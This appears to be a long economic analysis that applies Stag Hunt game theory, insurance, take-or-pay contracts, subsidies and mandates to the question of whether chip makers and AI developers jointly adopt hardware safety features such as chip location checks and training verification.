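A chip maker pays for a safety feature before any developer uses it, and a developer may pay for its software before knowing how well the chip will work. Suppose a firm spends k up front whether or not the other side adopts, receives a benefit g if both adopt, and neither gains nor loses by staying out. The firm would lose g − k by dropping out of joint adoption and k by adopting alone. Its adoption threshold is therefore k/g, the up-front cost as a share of the benefit. Joint adoption is still risk-dominant only if the two firms' thresholds sum to less than one.

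In an invented example, the chip maker gains 3 from joint adoption, after costs, and loses 2 if it adopts alone. The developer gains 4 and loses 1 in the same situations. Joint adoption is risk-dominant because the product of the two gains, 12, is larger than the product of the two losses, 2. Adopting is worthwhile for the chip maker if it thinks the developer is at least 40% likely to adopt, while the developer needs only 20% confidence in the chip maker.

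If the chip maker instead gains only 1 and loses 9, while the developer's numbers stay the same, the product of the two gains is 4 and the product of the two losses is 9, so non-adoption is risk-dominant. The chip maker's benefit before costs has doubled from 5 to 10, but its up-front cost has risen from 2 to 9, so it now needs to be 90% sure that the developer will adopt. If a contract or subsidy brought that cost below 8, joint adoption would be risk-dominant again.

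Few of the real numbers are public. The table lists the main items and what anyone can base an estimate on.

| Firm | Item | Effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Design work and chip area | Up-front cost | Guess |
| Chip maker | Delay to the chip | Up-front cost | Published estimates of the time, guess for the money |
| Chip maker | Servers for location checks | Running cost | Published estimates |
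| Chip maker | Sales lost to wary buyers | Cost, even if no developer uses the feature | Guess |
| Chip maker | Export permission | Benefit | Published estimate of possible sales, guess for the feature's part in winning them |
| Developer | Engineering time | Up-front cost | Guess |
| Developer | Slower runs | Smaller benefit | Measurable on existing chips, guess for new designs |
| Developer | Exposure of secrets | Smaller benefit | Guess |
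| Developer | Protection of model weights | Benefit | Guess |
| Developer | Proof of restraint | Benefit | Models with assumed numbers |

### The chip maker's side

Design costs are hard for outsiders to estimate. Ansari's survey of mechanisms leaves out chip area, power use and manufacturing complexity, though Ansari expects all three to affect the industry's willingness to adopt the mechanisms. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that an increase in overhead from 5% to 10% would not be fatal to their proposal, but those percentages are only illustrative. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through a chip, and predicts that this would require substantial work from the leading chip designers. A flaw in one block could also stop a legitimate customer's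 chip from working.

Major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The article also cites an estimate from IAPS, a think tank, that Nvidia could activate dormant location features in as little as six months. How much a delay hurts a chip company depends on what competitors release in the meantime. Aarne and Petrie observe that chip companies already cut corners on security testing to get products out quickly, which suggests that they consider delays harmful to their business.

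Location checks have the most detailed cost figures. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 servers near the world's major data centres at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". It recommends that an independent body run the servers, so the chip maker might not pay for them directly. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that the team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios and that physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing signals did.

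The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters to use security mechanisms such as location checks. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the export control agency $12 million between 2026 and 2031, and that its private mandate would cost less than $214 million a year. A chip maker could spend more than that, because the second estimate covers only the cost of supplying information for firms that need no export licence. The office does not count licence conditions as a mandate.

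All these sums are small compared with the sales at stake. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that US export rules would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, a more capable successor to Nvidia's H100. *Conditional export controls on AI chips*, which proposes tying export permission to features such as location verification, values 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. If such a feature made it possible to sell a million chips at that price, the sales would bring in $25 billion, about two thousand times the highest annual bill for location servers.

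But a chip maker that adds a safety feature may still not get permission to export, or may get permission and still not make the sales. O'Gara and colleagues think regulators might need extremely high confidence in the hardware before they relaxed existing controls, and find it more plausible that good hardware would stop controls from spreading to more countries. Even with Washington's permission, a company exporting to China needs Beijing to allow the imports. Crawford (2026), in *Where Are the Chips Now?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Chinese officials have separately objected to tracking functions, so a feature that satisfies one government could lead the other to object.

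The chip maker could lose more money from wary buyers than it spends on engineering. In Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025), the technology policy scholar John Villasenor said that many potential buyers would be uncomfortable with this sort of surveillance, and rightly so. He gave no figure, but if a feature drove away 1% of $25 billion in sales, the loss would be $250 million, or twenty times the highest server bill. The chip maker would lose these sales even if no developer used the feature, because buyers react to what is in the chip.

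Nvidia has campaigned with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill forbids these features, but the passage it quotes says only that the law does not require them. Either way, sales depend on what buyers believe about the chip, and the wording of an American law may not reassure buyers in Indonesia or Saudi Arabia.

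Nvidia's recent behaviour suggests that it can tolerate some of this risk. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require its location tool, Fleet Intelligence, for neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia gave no start date. The tool is free (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026), so customers lose only some privacy and convenience. Demand for Nvidia's chips still exceeds supply, so a buyer who objects has few alternatives, and Nvidia can probably sell the same chip to someone else. In a weaker market, a chip maker would recover less of the money it spent on an unpopular feature.

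Chip makers have some smaller reasons to adopt too. O'Gara and colleagues point out that customers have bought Nvidia's gaming chips in bulk for AI training, against its terms of service, and that monitoring would help Nvidia charge different prices for different uses. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) considers adoption a bigger obstacle than technical feasibility, but it argues that chip makers would prefer one multilateral standard to a separate product line for each country's rules.

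### The developer's side

A developer can measure the slowdown on an existing chip by running the same job with the feature on and off. The slowdown depends heavily on the workload, and even a small one is expensive at the largest scale. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that leading developers typically trained on more than 100,000 H100s. At $25,000 each, 100,000 of those chips cost $2.5 billion, so a hypothetical 5% slowdown would waste capacity worth $125 million. Some methods require far more computation. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove one statement about a model without revealing anything else, but Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse say in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (2025) that such proofs still take too much computation for all but narrow uses.

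There is no comparable measure for the developer's engineering time. Clusters differ in layout and in who supplied the networking equipment, and operators regularly replace failed chips, so the software has to handle varied and changing hardware. But a developer can wait for the chip before it starts writing the software, or stop early if the chip maker cancels the feature. It would therefore probably lose less than the chip maker if the other side didn't follow through, as in both invented cases.

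Leaked secrets are a more awkward problem for a developer because a leak can't be undone. A record of a training run could expose the data and methods that set a company apart from its competitors. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour chips that check compliance with the rules locally and report nothing about the job itself. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the developer would still have to trust that the chip doesn't transmit its records.

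The developer's most dependable benefit is protection of its model weights. O'Gara and colleagues explain that encrypting the traffic between chips would stop an attacker from reading the weights in transit. The H100 has hardware dedicated to encrypting its link to the server's processor, but they expect that protecting a model spread over many chips would also require encrypting the links between chips. The hardware for this would also help a verifier establish how many chips took part in a training run. A developer that wants the hardware for security has a reason to adopt it even if no regulator or rival asks for proof, and the chip maker can charge for it.

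Proof itself is useful if it replaces a more intrusive inspection or changes what other developers do. A regulator could create the first benefit by accepting a signed report in place of an audit. The two firms do not control whether other developers change their behavior.

### What each side knows and the other does not

The chip maker knows its firmware, the flaws in it and its plans for future chips. Outsiders can struggle to learn even whether a feature is possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview with Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, who said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that tracking was feasible.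 Foster had nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, so this is one supporter's account. If his account is accurate, tracking would be less difficult for Nvidia than its trade association implied.

Aarne and Petrie say that buyers usually can't easily judge how secure a chip is, and that a weakness planted during design could be very difficult to spot later. They mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. A chip maker that invests more in security than its competitors may therefore be unable to charge more for it, which lowers its benefit from adopting hardware safety features. Openly published designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra ease this problem because anyone can inspect them.

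The developer knows how it trains its models, how many chips it will want in a few years and whether it would switch the feature on. Its training methods matter because they may change while the chip is in development. O'Gara and colleagues report that developers are strongly interested in training one model across several distant clusters. A chip maker unaware of such plans could spend three years on a feature that measures single clusters.

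A dominant chip maker can demand some of this information. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report by The Information that Nvidia asks neoclouds who their customers are and how much capacity each needs before it allocates chips. Such lists show demand for computing power, but they give little evidence of whether customers would use a feature that slows their work. Asking developers directly may not help much either, because a developer loses nothing by expressing interest and can still ignore the feature once it is on the chip.

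### When joint adoption does not pay

The numbers so far are based on the assumption that each firm does better under joint adoption. That assumption may be false if most of the benefit goes to the public, and if it is false, the game is not a Stag Hunt.

If, in the first invented case, wary buyers cost the chip maker another 4 once developers start using the feature, the chip maker's benefit falls from 5 to 1, while its up-front cost is still 2. The threshold k/g is then 200%, which no probability can reach. Even if the chip maker were certain that the developer would adopt, it would lose 1 by joining in, so the only equilibrium is that neither firm adopts, even if the public would gain 20 from adoption. The obstacle is an externality, a benefit to others that the firm making the decision does not receive, and more trust between the two firms would not remove it.

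A payment from the developer might persuade the chip maker to add the feature. The developer still gains 4 in this example, so it could pay the chip maker anything between 1 and 4 and leave both better off. If the developer gained only half a point, no payment between the two firms would be enough, and the government would have to subsidize the feature or require it by law.

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg analysed a closely related problem in their 1995 article *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth"?*, with semiconductors as the leading example. In their model, one industry improves a general technology and many others develop applications for it. Improving the chip makes it more worthwhile to improve the applications, and vice versa. This is the same mutual dependence as in the Stag Hunt, except that each side chooses how much to invest, not just whether to take part.

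Each firm in the model invests until the next improvement stops paying for itself. The chip maker stops too early because it captures only part of the value it creates for its customers. Each customer also stops too early because it ignores how its own work enlarges the market for chips and so encourages improvements that benefit every other customer. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that arm's-length trade produces "too little, too late" innovation. The private knowledge of chip makers and developers slows progress further by making it difficult for each side to forecast what the other will develop.

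Players who reach the better equilibrium in the Stag Hunt have nothing left to gain, but in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model even the best equilibrium falls short of the largest possible joint gain. Suppose a basic safety feature is already in use, and a stronger version would cost the chip maker 3, bring it 1 in extra revenue and be worth 6 to developers after they paid the higher price. The industry would gain 4 overall, but the chip maker would lose 2, so it would keep selling the basic version. Chip makers and developers may therefore succeed in adopting a feature together and still end up with one too weak to prove much.

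The severity of the externality depends on the feature. It is mildest for confidential computing, which protects the developer's own assets. It is more serious for location checks, which mainly help a government enforce its export controls, although that government can reward the chip maker with permission to sell. It is most serious for training verification, much of whose benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe for people who neither buy nor sell chips.

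### Why the value of proof depends on rivals

A developer that proves it is holding back gains little if its rivals carry on. States face the same problem, which Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse call the assurance dilemma. They quote US Vice President JD Vance, who said he did not know whether the United States would consider pausing AI development, because China might not pause as well. Inspections alone would not resolve the dilemma, since computations leave no physical trace on a chip.

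Aarne and Petrie use a small model to study agreements that chips help verify. Two states have agreed to limit AI development, and either can break the agreement in secret. Once the other side notices, both race without restrictions. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, and losing the race and a catastrophe are each worth 0. Let W be the value of winning, q the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and p the probability that the side that cheats first wins if there is no catastrophe. Cheating is worth W(1 − q)p on average, and the agreement is stable if that is less than 1.

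With W at 1.5 and q at 0.1, the agreement is stable as long as p is below 0.74. If W rises to 2, with q still at 0.1, p has to be below 0.56. Verification hardware can keep p near one half if it detects cheating quickly enough for the other side to respond before the cheater builds up a lead.

Stability here means that neither side would cheat if it expected the other to comply. Aarne and Petrie do not work out which outcome is risk-dominant, but it can be calculated from their numbers by assuming that each side has an even chance of winning if both cheat at once. With W at 1.5 and q at 0.1, mutual cheating is worth 0.675 to each side, and complying while the other cheats is worth 1.35(1 − p). Compliance is then risk-dominant only when p is below about 0.62. Between 0.62 and 0.74, the agreement would survive among states that trusted each other, but a state that thought the other equally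 likely to cheat or comply would cheat. Detection therefore has to be faster to get a suspicious state to comply than a trusting one.

The leading state is the hardest to recruit. With the same values, a leader with an 80% chance of winning the race would refuse to sign, because racing is worth 1.08 to it. If the risk of catastrophe were 20%, racing would be worth only 0.96 and the leader would sign. Chips that block forbidden training runs, rather than just reporting them, do not necessarily make cheating less attractive, because a state that got around the block would be racing against rivals still bound by it, which could raise its chance of winning.

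In Aarne and Petrie's model, defeat by a rival is no better than a catastrophe. They concede that this is unrealistic and that correcting it could make cheating somewhat more tempting. The players in their model are states, which may care about survival in ways that companies do not.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Each chooses how fast to advance its AI. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research, rises at a fixed speed s, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. "Racing" means developing at full speed, and "pacing" means holding back so that safety research can keep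 up.

The outcome depends on h, a measure of the risk of disaster per unit of time when both firms race. If both race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − s)(α − β). When h is below this figure, racing is worth the risk to them even jointly, and they will not pace permanently. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − s)α, because its rival's progress still hurts it. When h is above this higher figure, even a firm facing a determined racer would rather slow down for a while, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two figures, racing and pacing are both equilibria and both firms prefer pacing. (These results are for strategies that depend only on the current state of the race.)

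When α is 2, β is 1 and s is 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, h is 0.9 and one firm starts slightly ahead. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival never stops racing, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. That loss is enough to keep both firms racing when each expects the other to race.

Only the middle range resembles a Stag Hunt. Below it, the firms race because they count only the profits they would lose in a disaster, not the harm it would do to many other people. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of that harm into account.

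Proof matters most in the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model so that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the result, which means a firm that cheats can pull ahead before its rival can respond. Pacing survives only if the lag before detection is short enough. With the same values of α, β and s, a discount rate of 3, and a risk that is constant above the threshold, the longest lag that still supports pacing works out to about 0.09 units of time when h is 0.6 and about 0.61 when h is 0.9. Firms that consider racing more dangerous can therefore tolerate detection almost seven times slower. If h is below 0.5, no amount of transparency leads to pacing.

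Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten the lag. Chips that report on training as it happens might do the same, if rivals trust the reports.

This makes the developer's side of the Stag Hunt depend on firms and states that are not part of it. Suppose 3 of the developer's gain of 4 in the first invented case came from rivals slowing down in response to its proof, and 1 from better protection of its weights. If the rivals ignore the proof, the developer's threshold rises from 20% to 50%. Joint adoption is still narrowly risk-dominant, because the chip maker's threshold is 40%. If the developer's weights were no better protected either, it would gain nothing from joint adoption and would have no reason to write the software, even if it were sure that the chip maker would build the feature.

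## How commitment, guarantees and private information change the outcome

Non-adoption was risk-dominant in the example where the chip maker gains 1 or loses 9 and the developer gains 4 or loses 1, with thresholds of 90% and 20%. That example assumes both firms choose at the same time, with no contract or payments between them. If they choose one after the other, the forecast changes to adoption by both.

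### Building first

Suppose the chip maker builds the feature, and the developer sees the finished chip before deciding whether to write the software. The developer now gets 4 if it writes the software and 0 if it doesn't, so it writes it. The chip maker can predict this, so it expects 1 from building and 0 from not building, and it builds. Both companies adopt the feature even though non-adoption is risk-dominant.

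The size of the stranded cost no longer matters either. A chip maker that stood to lose 900 would still build, because it would lose that money only if the developer acted against its own interest. Few boards would approve a project on that reasoning, and rightly, because it requires complete certainty about what the developer wants.

The first move also has to be hard to reverse. A new chip design takes two or three years, and early in that period the chip maker can drop a feature it has announced at little cost, so a developer has good reason to wait for working hardware. Even a finished chip may not be enough if the feature stays off until the chip maker releases signed firmware for it.

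Bargaining over the price can undo the result. Suppose the chip maker's benefit of 10 comes entirely from a higher price that the developer pays for chips with the feature. Once the chip maker has spent its 9, the developer can offer to pay only 5. The chip maker would rather have 5 than nothing, so it accepts and ends up 4 worse off than if it had never started. A chip maker that foresees this won't build the feature unless the two firms fix the price in advance. This problem, which economists call hold-up, is a bigger danger for a small chip company with one large customer than for Nvidia, whose customers compete for supply.

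The developer could also go first and write its software from a published specification. The chip maker would then get 1 from building and 0 from not building, so it would build. This order puts only 1 at risk instead of 9, although the developer might have to rewrite the software by the time the chip arrived.

### Doubt about what the developer wants

Suppose that the chip maker moves first but doesn't know whether the developer values the feature. With probability q, the developer gains 4 by using it. Otherwise, the feature would slow training so much that the developer would leave it off. Building the feature is worth q × 1 − (1 − q) × 9 to the chip maker, which is positive only if q is above 0.9.

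The 90% threshold applies again because the chip maker is still weighing a gain of 1 against a loss of 9. But it is now unsure how badly the feature would slow training, rather than what the developer will decide. A promise to cooperate is not much use if neither firm knows the size of the slowdown. Measurements would help more, and a developer could supply some by running its own jobs with confidential computing on existing chips.

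If q is 0.85, the chip maker doesn't build, because it would lose 0.5 on average. The developer would have gained 3.4 on average, so the two firms together miss an average gain of 2.9. In 85% of such cases, both firms would have been better off with the feature.

Farrell and Saloner (1985) reached a similar conclusion about technical standards. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, they asked whether the benefits of sharing a standard can trap an industry in an inferior one. They found that this cannot happen if the firms have identical preferences and complete information, but it can if information is incomplete, a result they call "excess inertia". A chip maker and a developer don't have identical preferences, but in the example both prefer joint adoption to the status quo, which is enough for the first mover to succeed when it knows the other firm's payoffs.

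A chip maker with several potential customers may need less confidence in each. Suppose each of five developers has an even chance of wanting the feature, and one user is enough to bring in the benefit of 10. If their preferences are independent, the chance that at least one wants it is about 97%, and the chip maker should build. If the chip maker needs two users, the chance falls to about 81%, and it should not build. In practice, developers' preferences are probably not independent. For example, if regulators give no credit for signed training records, all five developers will have less use for them.

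The outcome also depends on which firm moves first. If the developer writes its software before the chip exists, it needs only a 20% chance that the chip maker will follow. The developer also doesn't face the uncertainty about its own needs that stops the chip maker. Its spending on the software gives the chip maker evidence of interest, because a developer with no use for the feature would not pay for the work. This suggests that early specifications and test hardware could be valuable even if incomplete, because they let the developer, which has less to lose, move first.

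### What a developer's request is worth

A developer can tell the chip maker that it wants the feature. Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) explains why such statements may be worthless. In Aumann's game, two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if both play safe. If only one plays safe, that player gets 8 and the other gets nothing.

Before they choose, one player promises to cooperate. A sincere speaker wants the other player to believe the promise, because a player who cooperates gets 9 if the other does too and nothing otherwise. But a speaker who intends to play safe also wants to be believed, because a safe player gets 8 if the other cooperates and only 7 otherwise. Both kinds of speaker therefore make the same promise, and the listener learns nothing from it. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement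 to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do". This argument changed Harsanyi's mind about payoff dominance.

The argument applies when b is greater than d in the payoff table, meaning that a player who stays out does better if the other adopts. When b equals d, a player who stays out has no reason to mislead the other. When b is less than d, a player who stays out wants the other to stay out too, so a promise to adopt is good evidence that the player making it intends to.

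According to Charness, Joseph Farrell replied that Aumann's criticism is compelling if players choose their move before their message, but that the matter is unclear if they send the message first. A player who makes a promise before choosing a move, and expects to be believed, does best by keeping it. Messages often help in laboratory games, but Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, found, as Aumann predicted, that agreements are fragile when players strictly prefer that their opponent make a particular choice.

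A developer usually asks for a feature years before it has to decide whether to write software for it. If the chip maker knows that the feature is worth having, it does not need the request, because the developer will want to use the finished feature anyway. The request matters only if the chip maker is unsure whether the feature is useful to the developer. Even then, the chip maker can learn from the request only if a developer with little use for the feature would not make the same one.

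A developer that is unlikely to use the feature would often still ask the chip maker to build it. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it will want the feature by the time the chip arrives. If the chip maker builds the feature, the developer can wait and see, which is worth 0.4 to it on average. If not, it gets nothing, so it asks. From the request, the chip maker learns only that the chance is above zero, but it needs to know whether the chance is above 90%. A developer might also ask because it wants regulators to think it cares about verification.

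A developer's request for the feature is better evidence that it will use the feature if including it has a drawback for every customer. If the feature takes up chip area that could have gone to faster arithmetic, asking for it means asking for a slower chip, and a developer that doubts it will use the feature would prefer a chip without it. A chip maker could get the same kind of evidence by offering versions with and without the feature and asking for orders in advance.

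### Insurance and take-or-pay contracts

Money can do more than words because it changes the payoffs. One possibility is for a third party, such as a government or a foundation, to insure the chip maker's stranded cost. It pays the chip maker s if the chip maker builds the feature and the developer does not use it. The chip maker then loses 9 − s by building alone, and nothing else changes. If the firms choose at the same time, joint adoption is risk-dominant when

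1 × 4 > (9 − s) × 1,

so the insurance has to cover more than 5.

The developer could give a guarantee itself, in the form of a take-or-pay contract. This is a promise to use the feature or pay a set sum t if the chip maker has built it and the developer does not use it. The chip maker's loss from building alone falls to 9 − t, as with insurance. But the developer now also loses more by dropping out, because it gives up its gain of 4 and has to pay t. The condition becomes

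1 × (4 + t) > (9 − t) × 1,

which gives 2t > 5, so a payment of more than 2.5 is enough. (It is exactly half of the insurance figure only because the two remaining numbers are both 1.) At a payment of 3, the chip maker's threshold is about 86% and the developer's is 12.5%, and together they fall just below one.

A take-or-pay contract also deals with some of the doubt about what the developer wants. Suppose the developer is unsure whether it will want the feature in three years and puts the chance at r. If the chip maker builds, the two firms together gain 5 if the developer wants the feature and lose 9 if it does not, so the project is worthwhile for them if r is above 9/14, or about 64%. Without a contract, the chip maker would build only if r were above 90%. If the developer must pay t when it does not take the feature, the chip maker is willing to build if r > (9 − t)(1 − r), and the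 developer is willing to sign if 4r > t(1 − r). At t = 7.2, both conditions reduce to r > 9/14, so both firms want the contract exactly when the project is worthwhile for them together. If the developer knows r better than the chip maker does, the chip maker can also infer from its signature that r is above 9/14, which it could not infer from a request.

The contract has to define what counts as use, because a developer could otherwise switch on signed training records to avoid the payment and then keep no logs. The developer needs protection too, because a chip maker could deliver a version that is too slow or insecure to use and then demand the payment. An agreed test of the finished chip would reduce that risk.

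### Two mechanisms for starting coordination

A guarantee can sometimes work without anyone having to pay for it. *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* analyses an insurer who offers each player a policy that pays slightly more than the player's adoption cost if the others fail to adopt. Buying the policy and adopting is then better than staying out, whatever the others do, so no sensible player stays out. The insurance is therefore unnecessary, and each player saves the premium by adopting without it. The analysis predicts that everyone adopts and nobody buys a policy.

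With two firms, only one needs the offer. Suppose an insurer charges the chip maker a premium of 0.2 and pays it 9.5 if the developer does not use the feature. An insured chip maker that builds the feature ends up with 0.8 if the developer uses it and 0.3 if not, and both are better than the 0 it would get by not building. The developer can see that the chip maker will build, so it writes the software, and the chip maker does not need to claim on the policy. The insurer could instead make the same kind of offer to the developer, and would have to cover only slightly more than 1.

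An insurer who covers the whole cost has to trust the firm it insures, because a fully insured chip maker loses nothing if it builds a poor feature that no one uses. An insurer worried about this would probably cover only part of the cost, and adopting would then no longer be clearly better than staying out. Joint adoption might still be risk-dominant, as it is when the chip maker's cover is above 5, but risk dominance supports a less certain prediction.

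The other mechanism in *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt* is a vote on adoption. If every player votes yes, the votes become binding, and anyone who then fails to adopt pays a penalty at least as large as its adoption cost. Otherwise, nobody is bound. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter similarly collects backers' pledges only if a project reaches its target. Universal non-adoption remains an equilibrium, but a weak one, because a player loses nothing by voting yes and adopting only if the vote succeeds.

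For one chip maker and one developer, such a vote is just a contract that takes effect when both sign. It would be more useful if a chip maker needed commitments from several developers before starting a design. Both mechanisms depend on someone being able to enforce commitments, measure each player's cost and verify adoption. Verification may be easier than usual here because a chip that supports attestation can produce signed evidence that a feature is switched on.

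### Whom to subsidise

A subsidy differs from insurance because the recipient gets the money for adopting, whatever the other firm does. It raises the recipient's gain from joint adoption and lowers its loss from adopting alone. Sákovics and Steiner (2012), in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, work out the cheapest subsidy in a two-player game of this kind, assuming that players follow risk dominance. In the example, the chip maker's cost is 9 and its benefit is 10, while the developer's cost is 1 and its benefit is 5. If s₁ and s₂ are the subsidies, the two thresholds sum to no more than one when

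(9 − s₁)/10 + (1 − s₂)/5 ≤ 1.

Subsidising the chip maker alone takes at least 1, but subsidising the developer alone takes only 0.5, so the money should go to the developer, even though the chip maker is the reluctant one. Sákovics and Steiner's rule is to pay the player with the smaller benefit, because that player responds less to the other's adoption and so needs a direct incentive. The player with the larger benefit responds strongly once the other seems likely to adopt.

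The table compares the options when the firms choose at the same time. The first figure in each pair is the chip maker's, and x is the amount promised. The last column gives the value of x that makes joint adoption risk-dominant.

| Arrangement | Losses from dropping out | Losses from adopting alone | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 1 and 4 | 9 and 1 | – |
| Insurance for the chip maker | 1 and 4 | 9 − x and 1 | More than 5 |
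| Insurance for the developer | 1 and 4 | 9 and 1 − x | More than about 0.56 |
| Take-or-pay contract | 1 and 4 + x | 9 − x and 1 | More than 2.5 |
| Subsidy for the chip maker | 1 + x and 4 | 9 − x and 1 | More than 1 |
| Subsidy for the developer | 1 and 4 + x | 9 and 1 − x | More than 0.5 |

The amounts are not directly comparable as costs, because a third party that insures a firm pays nothing if both firms adopt, while one that offers a subsidy pays every time. The cheap options for the developer also work only if the chip maker knows that the developer can use the feature. The chip maker does not learn whether the feature would slow down training from the fact that the developer is insured against a missing chip.

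Earlier work on subsidies aimed for more certainty. Sákovics and Steiner explain that Ilya Segal, and later Bernstein and Winter, studied schemes that leave joint adoption as the only equilibrium. The cheapest of these is divide and conquer, in which the organiser pays some players enough to adopt even if nobody else does. The others then follow, and the organiser can charge them for taking part. In the example, the organiser could pay the developer 1 and charge the chip maker almost 1, nearly breaking even. If it paid the chip maker instead, it would have to pay 9 and could recover at most 4 from the developer.

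Such schemes can be unfair. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2003) shows that the best scheme may reward identical people differently for the same work. Suppose two developers each hesitate to adopt a feature because it is useful only if both have it. Paying one of them enough to adopt it whatever the other does is cheaper than paying both, since the other will then adopt it without payment. A government might find this difficult to defend to the developer that got nothing.

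*Comparing Subsidies to Solve Coordination Failure* (Heijmans and Suetens, 2025) experimentally compared divide-and-conquer subsidies with equally expensive ones that only made the better equilibrium risk-dominant. The latter increased coordination more effectively or at a lower cost.

When there are many players, Sákovics and Steiner recommend subsidising the ones whose adoption matters most to others and who depend least on others. They give the example of shopping malls, whose developers offer large rent discounts to well-known department stores. These stores attract customers for the smaller shops, but their own sales depend little on their neighbours. The AI equivalent might be a leading developer whose use of a feature would persuade rivals and regulators to take it seriously, and which would gain little if rivals used it too.

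Guimaraes and Jardanovski (2022), in *Who matters in dynamic coordination problems?*, model players who revise their decisions at different rates. They find that the optimal subsidy does not depend on those rates, at least for a planner with unlimited funds and the power to commit to future payments. Under those conditions, a chip maker would not need a larger subsidy than a developer just because it can change course only every few years while the developer can change its software at any time.

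### One firm that designs both the chip and the model

A company that makes both the chip and the model does not need to coordinate with another firm. It adopts because the two sides' combined gain is 5 if it does and 0 if it does not. It would also adopt in some cases where separate firms would not, such as when the chip side loses 1 and the model side gains 4.

A developer that designs its own AI chips can specify a safety feature itself. Google is the clearest case, since it trains its Gemini models on chips it designs. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, Google already uses a hardware-enabled mechanism to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Other developers have moved in the same direction. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was designing its own AI chips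 with the chip company Broadcom and planned to deploy the first ones in the second half of 2026.

Common ownership solves the coordination problem only for the firm's own models. Google also supplies chips to outside developers, including Anthropic, and the two-player game still applies between Google and each of them.

Common ownership also makes the evidence less convincing. If the developer's company designed the chip and put the signing keys on it, outsiders have to trust that the chip division did not help the model division cheat. A firm that checks its chips only for its own security does not have this problem, because it has no reason to deceive itself. A firm that wants to prove restraint to others would probably have to let outsiders inspect the design and control how keys get onto the chips. Google could therefore adopt a training verification feature more easily than Nvidia and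 OpenAI could together, but would find it harder to persuade outsiders with the results.

### Mandates and export licences

In the example, a legal mandate on either firm is enough to get both to adopt the feature. If the law requires the chip maker to build it, as the Chip Security Act would for location checks, the developer will use it, because it gets 4 by using it and 0 otherwise. If the law instead requires the developer to provide proof that only the feature can supply, the chip maker can count on a customer and will build the feature to gain 1.

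The choice of which firm to put under a mandate matters more when one of them does not benefit from joint adoption. If the developer gains nothing from using the feature, a mandate on the chip maker puts an unused feature on every chip. If joint adoption would leave the chip maker worse off, a mandate on the developer works only if the developer can pay the chip maker enough to cover the loss. The law also has to set a minimum quality, because a firm that builds the feature only to comply will tend to build the cheapest version allowed.

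A weak minimum safety standard can be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as health care. The general-purpose company first chooses how much to invest in performance and in safety. The specialist then adds its own investment, and the two firms share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either firm or both.

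Suppose the regulator sets a minimum safety level only for the specialist, at or slightly below what the product would have reached anyway. Without the rule, the general company invests in safety partly because a less safe product would earn less. With the rule, it can cut its investment and leave the specialist to make up the difference. The specialist has to reach the minimum but has no reason to go further, so the product can end up less safe than it would have been without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule has this effect whenever costs are quadratic and the firms would invest in both safety and performance if unregulated. This does not happen if the rule applies only to the general company.

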